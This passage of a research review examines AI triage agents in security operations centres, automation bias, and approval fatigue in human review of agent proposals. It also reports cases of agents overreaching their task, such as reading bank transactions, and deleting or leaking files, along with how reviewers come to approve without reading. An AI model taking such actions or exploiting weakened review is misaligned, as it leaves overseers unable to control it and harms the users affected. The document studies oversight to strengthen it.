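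The debate between the roles does not seem to explain the drop in missed attacks. All 31 times the Judge overturned the Strategist, it corrected a false alarm, so it recovered none of the attacks that the Strategist had dismissed. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same as the full system. Much of the gain therefore probably came from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions are to try other searches when the first ones find little, and not to treat an empty result as proof that an alert is benign.

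The test was also fairly narrow. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the results mostly concern an intruder scanning a website. The main model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, although a small open-weight model from 2026 did equally well on the 300 alerts.

In a second staged attack, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so it found only the alert it had started from. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the dismissal. A person reading the record would have seen three roles agree, and could have caught the mistake only by thinking of a search the Strategist had not run. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested how analysts use the record.

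### Right verdicts on thin evidence

An agent can also reach the right verdict without finding much. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alert parroting" for an agent repeating the alert's contents and adding no evidence of its own. The team, at Amazon Web Services, built 794 test cases by replaying patterns from real incidents in cloud accounts set up for the purpose. Security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each case should uncover, and marked those that were not in the alert.

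Amazon's own agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, but it found only 41.9% of the facts that were not already in the alert. The last two figures may be too high, because the paper's breakdown by attack type gives about 69% and 34% instead.

A correct verdict may be enough for an analyst to decide whether to suspend the accountant's account, even with half the facts missing. The analyst needs more of those facts to judge whether the suspension will stop the attack. If the intruder has also created a second account that the agent hasn't found, the analyst will approve a sensible suspension and the intruder will still have access.

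A reviewer would need different logs from the agent's to find some of the missing facts. The agent worked from CloudTrail, Amazon's record of actions taken in a cloud account, which does not show what programs do inside a machine. In cases involving malicious files, the agent found 18% of the new facts and classified more than half of the false alarms as attacks.

Attacks made up 60% of these test cases, far more than in a real queue. In the earlier example of 1,014 alerts with 14 real ones, an agent with the headline rates would flag about 280, of which about 266 would be false alarms. Begimher and colleagues report that human analysts reject 70 to 80% of false alarms, so the agent is no worse than people at this, but someone would still have to check all 280 alerts.

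### What a vendor's accuracy figure measures

Tsegai's and Begimher's teams could count missed attacks because they knew which alerts were real. Vendors measuring their products on customers' alerts usually don't know this, so they compare the agent's verdicts with analysts' verdicts.

CrowdStrike reported in February 2025 that Charlotte AI agreed with the company's own expert analysts on more than 98% of triage decisions, and said that this demonstrated its accuracy. A CrowdStrike data sheet gives the figure only as "+98% accuracy". *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*, a post by a Google employee using the name WendyWillner (2025), describes a similar measure. Google calls it "verdict alignment" and compares its agent's verdicts with those of human experts on the same alerts, but the post gives no rate.

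When the agent and the analyst make the same mistake, it counts as agreement. Suppose that 14 of 1,014 alerts are real attacks. The agent and the analyst both catch the same seven attacks, dismiss the other seven, and disagree about ten harmless alerts. They would agree on 1,004 alerts, or 99%, and miss half the attacks.

Agreement does put limits on overall accuracy if someone knows how often the analysts are right. For verdicts that are either malicious or benign, let A be the rate of agreement and H the analysts' accuracy. Then

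A + H − 1 ≤ agent's accuracy ≤ 1 − |A − H|

If the analysts are right 95% of the time and the agent agrees with them 98% of the time, the agent is right between 93% and 97% of the time. But vendors rarely publish their analysts' accuracy. Even if they did, overall accuracy would be a poor guide to missed attacks.

Analysts and an AI agent are also more likely to make the same mistakes than if their errors were independent. CrowdStrike trained Charlotte AI on millions of its analysts' past decisions, so the model could have learned to dismiss the same attacks they tended to dismiss. The analysts and the agent may also work from the same logs, and would then both miss anything the logs leave out.

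Elastic reports that its agents' accuracy in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92%, measured by comparing the AI's verdict with the reason the analyst gave for closing the case. The analyst sees the AI's verdict before choosing that reason, so the two judgments are not independent. Elastic has since added a button that closes the case and records the AI as correct in one click, which makes agreeing with the AI easier than disagreeing.

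The agents then receive the analysts' closures as evidence for the next alert from the same rule, with an instruction to treat them as the truth. If the agents wrongly call an alert benign and a hurried analyst approves the verdict, the next such alert is more likely to receive the same verdict, and the accuracy figure goes up.

Some of Elastic's improvement is probably real. The company gave its agents better information, and its analysts had been ignoring the AI's summaries back when they were often wrong. But each summary opens with the verdict, a confidence percentage and a short reason. Next come one or two sentences that Elastic tells the model to write without hedging, for someone with five seconds to read them. An analyst who stops there has seen how confident the agent was but has not checked any of the searches behind the verdict.

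## What reviewers do when the agent is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting mistakes in an agent's verdicts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own examination would have led to a different conclusion. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, cites a standard definition that covers two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following wrong advice, and an omission error by overlooking a problem because the machine did not report it. An analyst who agrees with a wrong "benign" verdict makes a commission error. If a SOC lets the agent close that alert without an analyst reading it, the miss is an omission error.

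The simplest measure is the share of people who follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that, on an identification task, 8.3% of West Point cadets and 18.2% of the general public followed the AI when it was wrong. Some people would make the same mistake without advice, so the study counted only easy cases. A control group that judges the same cases without advice is better because it shows how many mistakes the advice adds.

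The best evidence on security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

### How the trial worked

Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
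- The aware group (56) saw the emails the agent had rated malicious first. They also saw each verdict and could open a short explanation.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

Every analyst labelled 25 emails "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not change an answer later. Each email came with a folder of screenshots, message text, links and attachments that Microsoft had made safe to open.

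The emails came from a random sample of 93, of which experts classified 11 as malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes for the analysts to catch. To make a missed attack, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to harmless and replaced the explanation with one that suited a harmless email. For example, a phishing email posing as Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He made ten missed attacks and five false alarms, and checked that no explanation obviously contradicted its email.

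Each analyst's queue contained one missed attack and one false alarm, along with four attacks and 19 harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. The agent therefore had 80% precision and 80% recall, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. The aware analysts also learned that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were right.

Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Bono multiplied each analyst's accuracy percentile by their speed percentile, and paid $85 to the top tenth, $70 to the second tenth, $55 to the third, and $35 to everyone else who made an honest effort.

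This scheme rewarded trust in the agent. Someone who quickly copied all 25 of its verdicts would have scored 35 points out of 40. The published error rates imply an average of about 33 points in the aware group and 29 in the control group. The analysts could not have known those averages, but the aware ones knew that the agent was usually right and that speed was rewarded. A SOC that judges its analysts by how fast they clear the queue gives them a similar incentive.

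### Attacks the agent had cleared

The table gives the share of emails each group misjudged. The control analysts never saw the agent's verdicts, so their error rates show how hard the same kinds of email were to judge without help.

| Email and agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly rated malicious | 12% | 18% | −6 |
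| Harmless, correctly rated benign | 14% | 35% | −21 |
| Harmless, wrongly rated malicious | 54% | 48% | +6 |
| Attack, wrongly rated benign | 46% | 17% | +29 |

The aware analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. Each person saw one such email, so these figures represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The 95% interval for the difference is about 12 to 46 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The control group missed these planted attacks about as often as the other attacks, so the planted ones were not unusually difficult.

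Part of the difference may come from the order of the emails rather than the agent's verdict. The aware analysts saw the wrongly cleared attack among their last 20 emails, which contained no other attacks, while the control analysts could see it anywhere in a mixed queue. People may look less carefully after a long run of harmless emails, even without a verdict. The blind group had the same ordering but no verdicts, so its error rate would separate the two effects, but Bono does not report it.

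Some deference was also reasonable. If p is the chance that an email is an attack, an analyst expects 4p points for answering "malicious" and 1 − p for answering "not malicious", so "malicious" is the better answer only when p is above 20%. An analyst who knows that 95% of the agent's benign verdicts are right starts with p at 5% after such a verdict, and needs fairly strong evidence before overruling it.

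Signal detection theory can separate how readily people answer "malicious" from how well they tell attacks from harmless emails. Let h be the share of attacks that people call malicious and f the share of harmless emails they call malicious. With z converting each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, the ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Among emails the agent rated benign, the aware group called 54% of the attacks (h) and 14% of the harmless emails (f) malicious, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. For the same kinds of email, the control group's rates were 83% and 35%, which give a d′ of about 1.3. The aware analysts were much less willing to call these emails malicious, but no better at telling attacks from harmless emails. Their reluctance explains both why they made fewer errors on harmless emails and why they missed more attacks.

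### Did analysts rubber-stamp malicious verdicts?

Bono reports that the aware analysts were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept a false alarm or to confirm a real attack, and that they spent 53% longer on malicious emails.

The comparison on false alarms is too small to settle the question. Each analyst saw only one, and about 30 of the 56 aware analysts accepted it, while 25 of the 52 control analysts called the same kind of email malicious unaided. The standard error of the difference is

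√(0.54 × 0.46 / 56 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 52) ≈ 0.096

and the 95% interval is

0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.096, or about −13 to +25 points.

A malicious verdict could therefore have made analysts somewhat more sceptical or swayed them almost as much as a benign verdict seems to have. The trial also does not quite establish that analysts defer more to benign verdicts than to malicious ones, because the 23-point difference between the two effects has an interval of roughly −2 to +48 if they are treated as independent.

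The extra time is weak evidence of careful checking. The aware analysts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, and the control analysts spent 1.9. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but two seconds is too short to open a folder and inspect an email.) The aware analysts also had an explanation to read, and most of their malicious emails were among the first five, when they were still getting used to the task.

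These analysts rejected 46% of the agent's false alarms and 12% of its correct malicious verdicts, so they were not rubber-stamping in the everyday sense. An employer would want to know whether those rejections improved the result.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 119 are attacks, about the same proportion as in Bono's sample. An agent with 80% precision and recall would rate 119 emails malicious: 95 attacks and 24 false alarms. At the trial's error rates, reviewers would reject 11 of the false alarms but also 11 of the attacks. Precision would rise from 80% to about 87%, but the share of attacks caught would fall from 80% to 70%. Under the trial's scoring, the reviewers would gain 11 points and lose 44.

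Approval would be more useful where a false alarm does more harm, for example if accepting the verdict suspends the accountant's account on payday. A SOC's own analysts might also do better than these outsiders, who did not know which companies Microsoft's employees normally deal with and had nobody to ask.

### What "6.5 times" measures

In Bono's main results, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of their time and were 77% more accurate. Both figures assume that analysts read only the emails rated malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the 93 emails. Only 11 of those emails were attacks, and an agent that catches 76% of attacks would still catch all 11 about one time in 20.

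The gain is smaller under less favourable assumptions, but still large:

| Attacks among reported emails | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per minute, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

Bono compared the aware and blind groups and estimated that 78 to 87% of each gain came from skipping the emails rated benign. The rest came from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

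The accuracy figure is an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). It rose from 0.53 in the control group to 0.93 with a perfect agent, and to 0.77 with one that had 80% precision and recall. Much of the increase is automatic, because analysts who read only the emails a perfect agent rates malicious see no false alarms, so their precision must be 100%.

With the 80% agent, recall was 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Bono adjusted for experience because first-year analysts caught more attacks and the aware group had fewer first-year analysts. After adjustment, recall was 4 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.497), and he concludes that the agent saved time without reducing protection. But he had set out to learn whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either way. The p-value implies a 95%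 confidence interval of roughly −16 to +8 points, so the agent could have reduced recall substantially.

Microsoft's marketing materials give the trial's 6.5-fold figure without its unit of time. *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025) lists "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" among the agent's early results, and *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) states that the agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone. The trial cannot support that claim. Its control analysts found 79% of the attacks, so even a perfect agent could find only about 1.3 times as many.

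### Closing benign-rated emails unread

Microsoft closes emails that are rated benign without having an analyst read them. Bono recommends this practice, which he calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. He argues that analysts who see a benign verdict will probably agree with it, so asking them to read these emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

In the example of 1,000 reports, the agent would clear 881 emails, 24 of them attacks. Reviewers who saw its verdicts would catch about 13 of those attacks. Reading all 881 emails at 1.8 minutes each would take 26 hours, or two hours for each attack found, compared with roughly four minutes for each attack in the pile rated malicious. Reviewers would also wrongly flag 14% of the harmless emails in the cleared pile, or about 120, and someone would have to deal with those. Reading the cleared pile is worthwhile only if catching one more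 attack is worth two hours of reading and about nine false flags.

The planted mistakes may make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. The agent had correctly recognised all ten of these attacks before Bono changed its verdicts. An attack that really fools the agent probably looks more harmless and would fool more people too.

The same results can also support keeping human review. If the benign verdict caused analysts to miss more attacks, their review had little value partly because they were shown the verdict. If reviewers read the 881 emails without seeing any verdicts and performed like the control group, they would catch about 20 of the 24 attacks, though they would also flag 300 harmless emails and take 35 hours. They would probably do worse in practice, because attacks would make up under 3% of what they read instead of 20%. Even so, the aware analysts caught more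 than half of the cleared attacks, while closing the emails unread would catch none. Two hours of an analyst's time is well spent if the attack would have given an intruder access to the accountant's mailbox.

In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article for a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) would let an agent investigate by itself within set permissions but would put tighter limits on its right to end an investigation. One of his reasons is that an agent can find no sign of an attack because a log never arrived.

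The more attacks an agent misses, the more reviewers could add. If a phishing agent missed 3% of the 119 attacks, as Tsegai and colleagues' system did on network alerts, reviewers would spend about 26 hours finding two of the missed attacks. If it missed 40%, as the best earlier method did, they would find about 26 in the same time, or one an hour. Tsegai and colleagues still present their more reliable system as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

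For phishing reports, closing most benign-rated emails unread seems defensible if the company knows its own agent's recall. To measure recall, someone has to read a random sample of the cleared emails, preferably without seeing the agent's verdicts. Reading about 100 emails would take four hours at the control group's pace, and with an 80% agent, the sample would contain two or three attacks.

The case is weaker for the identity and cloud alerts that the same agent now handles. Microsoft cites improvements in "controlled evaluations" when it introduces the extended agent, but Bono's trial covered only emails. An employee may never click the link in a wrongly cleared email, whereas a suspicious rule in the accountant's mailbox may mean that an intruder is already inside. Closing that alert by mistake would probably do more harm, and the trial did not measure how often the agent would make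 that mistake.

### Other experiments with wrong advice

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured automation bias more directly in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* by counting people who abandoned a correct answer. They asked 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 to find intrusions in network data, with help from a chatbot. None were professional analysts.

| What participants did | Phishing | Intrusion |
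|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to match correct advice | 14 cases | 14 cases |
| Changed a right answer to match wrong advice | 3 cases | 5 cases |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 cases | 6 cases |

The chatbot's advice helped more often than it hurt, but only 9% of its phishing responses and 13% of its intrusion responses were wrong, so the counts are weak evidence of how well people resist bad advice. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, were also old. In the phishing task, Tariq and colleagues found that the odds of people following an answer were almost five times as high when it was definite as when it was hedged.

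Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a similar result among master's students. Students with a language model did better on routine tasks such as spotting phishing, but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions when matching defences to complex attacks. A reviewer would also have the most trouble checking advice about complex attacks.

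Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check, but they can also increase over-reliance, according to the research review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Microsoft promotes its agent's explanations as a way for analysts to make decisions without "repeating manual steps". But an analyst who reads a convincing explanation for a wrongly cleared email may have to repeat some of those steps to find the mistake.

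*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation in a test with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants classified 65% of alerts correctly with confidence bars alone, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with an explanation of what would have changed the AI's verdict, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional rationale. Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically. Rajhans, who works for Palo Alto Networks, does not report separate results for wrong AI verdicts, so the better displays may have helped mainly by making correct advice more persuasive.

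People can also distrust correct advice. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged recommendations taken from Dutch government security reports. They disagreed with a recommendation more often when it was attributed to an AI than to a person. SOC analysts who shared that attitude would reject some of the agent's correct verdicts along with its mistakes.

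*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes a simulated SOC where some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately misleading. Participants who encountered an error early kept checking and overriding the AI even after it improved, while those who first saw it succeed came to accept its recommendations almost automatically. Confident wording also increased acceptance. The paper does not give the number of participants or any error rates. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants encountered an early error.

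Evidence from working SOCs is even thinner. In a study by Banstola and colleagues, analysts at a university changed many alarming verdicts but accepted every benign one, and nobody planted mistakes to test whether they were right to accept them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 40 participants, 15 of them practitioners, but leaves it for future work.

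Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance above invented facts as a concern about language models. One described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The study proposes testing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model's help, while varying the model's reasoning, citations and stated confidence.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they favoured work done entirely by people or entirely by software, with little desire for a mix of the two. Approving an agent's proposals is such a mix, so many analysts might prefer not to do it.

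## How repeated approval becomes habit

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as requests for approval accumulate. It differs from automation bias, which can lead an analyst to defer to even the first verdict an agent shows them. Each analyst in Bono's phishing trial judged only 25 emails, so the trial didn't measure how carefully the same people would read emails after judging thousands.

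Approval fatigue and automation bias can each occur without the other. An analyst who distrusts the agent may still stop opening the logs after a month of sound proposals, and a rested newcomer may accept the first proposal because it sounds expert. A control group like Bono's can reveal automation bias, but detecting approval fatigue requires comparing a person's early decisions with their later ones.

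### More proposals than anyone can check

Some unread approvals are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an agent sends one analyst 120 proposals in an eight-hour shift. That leaves four minutes for each, with no breaks. If a real check takes twelve minutes, because the analyst has to search the mail logs and ring the accountant's manager, the analyst can check 40 proposals at most. With T for the time available, n for the number of proposals and c for the length of a real check, the share that can get one is

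T / (n × c) = 480 / (120 × 12) = 1/3

An analyst who fully checked every proposal would end the shift with 80 still waiting, or 16 hours of work, and another 120 would arrive the next day. To keep up, the analyst has to either check some proposals properly and approve the rest unread, or spend a third of the time needed on each. If six of the 120 are wrong, a random sample of 40 will contain two of them on average. Guessing which proposals deserve attention can improve on that, but it won't help with wrong proposals that look routine.

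Even 40 checks a day is a high estimate. Torq puts the time spent overseeing AI output at 8.6 hours a week, which is enough for only 43 twelve-minute checks.

### What 25 practitioners described

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* gives the fullest account of how security staff think review weakens over time. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, for 79 minutes on average. The group included seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to test it. All 25 had used language models.

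Each participant sketched an ideal SOC workflow built around a language model and then argued against it. The researchers then asked participants to rate five risks: invented facts, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating of the five in almost every interview. The list did not include attacks on the model itself, such as hidden instructions in an email, but many participants raised those unprompted.

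The researchers labelled claims based on actual use as experience and all others as expectation. A few participants, speaking from experience, admitted that they do not always verify a model's output. They and others blamed people more than technology for this, and the researchers grouped the reasons they gave into seven causes.

| Cause | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts with little knowledge of the field trust suggestions more than senior staff do |
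| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift towards accepting output uncritically |
| Time pressure | A heavy workload makes accepting the output a tempting shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less capacity for critical evaluation |
| Presentation | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
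| Identification | People who share a decision with an AI feel less personally accountable |

Familiarisation, normalisation, time pressure and burnout can increase as people handle more approvals, so they fit approval fatigue. A lack of expertise or a persuasive explanation can mislead someone on the first request, which is automation bias. Feeling less accountable could contribute to both. The researchers did not specify which of the seven causes participants had noticed in their own work and which they had inferred.

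One SOC manager described how human review could gradually lapse. People come to trust a language model because it works in their daily lives, then bring it to work, where it also does fine. At some point "they skip the review, because it's easier, right? And then they skip it again". Eventually the model makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The researchers classed this as an expectation, so it is an informed forecast and not a report of events in the manager's SOC.

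The forecast is plausible because skipping a review usually has no consequence that the analyst sees, and each uneventful approval makes the next review easier to skip. If an agent is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, an analyst who approves 50 proposals unread has a 36% chance that all of them were correct. If a wrong proposal locks out an accountant, for example, the accountant calls the help desk, and the analyst may never hear about it.

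Earlier research found that false alarms wore analysts down, but the participants in this study worried most about real attacks that a trusted model would dismiss. The remark that gave the study its title came from the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, whose SOC already uses a language model to triage impossible-travel alerts like the accountant's. The researchers do not connect the remark to any particular attack that the team missed.

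A majority thought language models should therefore err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people, a view the researchers again classed as expectation. Acting on that view would make approval fatigue worse. If a more cautious agent sent the analyst 180 proposals a shift instead of 120, the analyst could give a twelve-minute check to only 22% of them, down from 33%, and more of the proposals would be mistaken.

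Many participants wanted the model to show its reasoning and sources so they could verify its answers. Others doubted this would help. One analyst warned that citations are not always reliable, and an engineer had observed that a model can give sound written reasoning and still be wrong. Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although participants generally thought the model helps junior staff most.

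Most participants described human review of the model's output as standard practice, and one engineer said experienced colleagues cross-check it by hand. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to overstate how thoroughly they check things. The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners in many organisations expect review to erode, but only a few participants gave evidence that it already has.

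### Permission prompts outside security

Research on coding agents and personal assistants comes closer to observing habitual approval. These agents often ask permission before they run a command, delete a file or spend money, and their users answer far more of these prompts than most SOC analysts do today.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group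 wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Group | Prompts per person | Time per prompt | Overreaching actions approved, of those shown | Same, without the airport call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action (34 people) | 18 | 8 seconds | 40% | 32% |
| Model decides what to ask about (44) | 10 | 12 seconds | 46% | 40% |
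| Own rules decide (35) | 10.9 | 9 seconds | 67% | 61% |

The last column excludes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and few people would consider harmful. Even with that call excluded, people let through between a third and three fifths of the overreaching actions they saw.

These results do not show approval fatigue. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreaching actions, and the whole session took about eleven minutes, too short for a habit to form. The groups also differed in which prompts they saw. People who wrote rules were prompted only for actions they had marked "ask", so anyone who chose "never" for private data got no such prompts to refuse. That doesn't account for the whole gap, since 60% of all overreaching actions in the rule-writing group went ahead, even with the blocked ones included in the total.

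The experiment does show that a person's answer to a prompt can differ from what they said they wanted. Before the simulated day began, participants said which actions they would let an assistant take. In 56 cases, someone in the rule-writing group was later prompted to approve an action they had answered "never" to, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Participants in all three groups still reported a high sense of control.

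Some programmers who use coding agents every day say they become less careful about permission requests as the requests repeat. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar things. Another stopped reading requests altogether when a delivery was three hours away.

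The decline varied by type of request. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. But these figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share of people who have grown careless is higher. The survey also did not measure how often people approved something harmful.

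Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether users are rubber-stamping. If 7% of the requests were harmful, a careful user who refused only those would have the same approval rate as a careless user who refused 7% at random, but the careless user would approve 93% of the harmful requests.

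*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command that starts an installation script, and a user who approves the command also approves whatever the script contains.

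In the 80 cases of automatic approval, no prompt appeared, so users could not have clicked through one without reading it. Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. That is consistent with what programmers told Salerno and colleagues, but a public report of lost files rarely establishes why the user changed the setting months earlier. The collection also leaves out cases where a prompt prevented damage, so it cannot show how well approval works overall. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218, which makes user review the least common of the three factors.

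### What carries over to analysts

The strongest reason to expect the same pattern in a SOC is that security staff and programmers independently named familiarity, time pressure and fatigue as reasons for checking less. In both settings, most requests are sound, each one interrupts other work, and the prompt often shows an action without its consequences.

Analysts have some advantages. They are trained to spot deception, and judging doubtful activity is their job, whereas a programmer sees a prompt as an obstacle to finishing something else. An employer can also review analysts' decisions, while Yan's participants had nothing at stake in a simulation that paid them $10.

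The analyst's task is also harder than the programmer's. A programmer who asked an agent to fix one file will notice if it tries to delete another. The analyst never gave the agent a task of that kind and has to find out from scratch whether the accountant is travelling. The accountant also suffers most of the harm from a wrong approval, while a programmer who approves carelessly loses their own files.

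Analysts in a SOC may not keep up the extra care that programmers take over risky requests. For a programmer, a request to delete something stands out among dozens of requests to read files. An analyst who approves containment sees mostly requests to suspend accounts or isolate machines, so the thirtieth looks no riskier than the first.

Programmers can turn off approval prompts with one setting, but in a SOC that choice usually belongs to an administrator, who might stop the prompts for isolation by relabeling it as a non-sensitive action, as Palo Alto Networks allows. Analysts with approval fatigue who can't turn off the prompts may instead approve requests without reading them, which leaves a record that looks like careful review.

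### What AI companies told the US government

Companies that build agents have acknowledged the problem. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, summarizes the replies to a public consultation on the security of AI agents held by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, describes what three of the companies wrote about approval. Anthropic and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and sells agents, both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. As users get used to confirmation prompts, they approve actions without scrutiny, and the prompts stop working as a check. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

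Anthropic (2026) also argues in its submission that if a person has to approve every action, much of the efficiency gain disappears and "the person might as well do the task directly". It would have people set the direction, review the results and step in when something goes wrong. Perplexity's submission, published in adapted form as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on conventional software and recommends that ordinary code enforce fixed rules for actions with serious consequences.

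All three companies sell agents, and fewer approval steps make an agent more useful to buyers, so their preferred answer should be treated with caution. Their account of the problem is more credible, because they concede that a safeguard in their own products weakens with use, and users report the same. But that account does not settle which approvals to drop. Suspending the accountant's account would seem to count as higher-impact under Microsoft's test, yet the company's attack disruption feature suspends accounts without human approval.

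Bengio and colleagues also cite measurements by Anthropic that only partly fit the idea that oversight steadily declines. Experienced users of its agents approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may have stopped reading each request and started watching the work as a whole. That approach suits an hour-long coding task, which the user can stop halfway. But suspending an account takes only a moment, so an analyst who had stopped reading proposals would have no chance to interrupt it.

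An attacker could also exploit approval fatigue. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause it. In a SOC, an intruder might set off dozens of minor alerts before taking over an accountant's mailbox, so that the agent's proposal about the mailbox reaches an analyst who has spent the past hour clicking "approve".

Fatigue can also distort decisions about how much freedom to give an agent. The Singapore Consensus describes relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. If reliability is judged by how many of the agent's proposals analysts accept, a tired team will make the agent look better than a careful team would. Salerno and colleagues warn that when software learns from its users' decisions, a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference.

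### Measurements nobody has published

No published field measurements show how SOC analysts' decision times and refusal rates change as they approve an agent's proposals over several months. Researchers have spent that long inside SOCs, but with other aims. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two PhD students in a multinational company's SOC for six months. The students built language-model tools with the analysts for tasks such as writing queries and tracing the cause of an incident, and saw scepticism give way to regular use. Growing use could mean that the analysts had found the tools trustworthy, had stopped checking them, or both.

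The university study by Banstola and colleagues comes nearest to measuring this habit, because it recorded how long analysts took and which verdicts they changed. But the researchers kept improving the agent during the trial, so if the analysts had become quicker or changed fewer verdicts, the cause could have been either habit or a better agent.

A useful study would follow each analyst's decisions in order, recording how many proposals they had already handled that day and in total. Vendors and their customers may already have much of this data. Decision times and refusal rates would still be ambiguous on their own, because practice also makes people faster at checking, and refusals should fall if the agent improves.

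To separate habit from skill, the researchers would also have to plant errors, as Bono did, and see whether analysts catch fewer of them as the months pass. They would need about 80 planted errors at the start and 80 at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, assuming each decision is independent. In a team of ten, that is a manageable eight per analyst each time.

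## The argument from attacker speed

Even an approver who never tires takes time to decide, and an intruder can use that time to move deeper into the network. Some people in the security industry conclude that the approver should go. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wants companies to take AI off the leash so that it can find and fix threats at machine speed. The argument runs as follows:

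1. Intruders move from the first system they compromise to others within minutes.
2. A person takes longer than that to approve containment.
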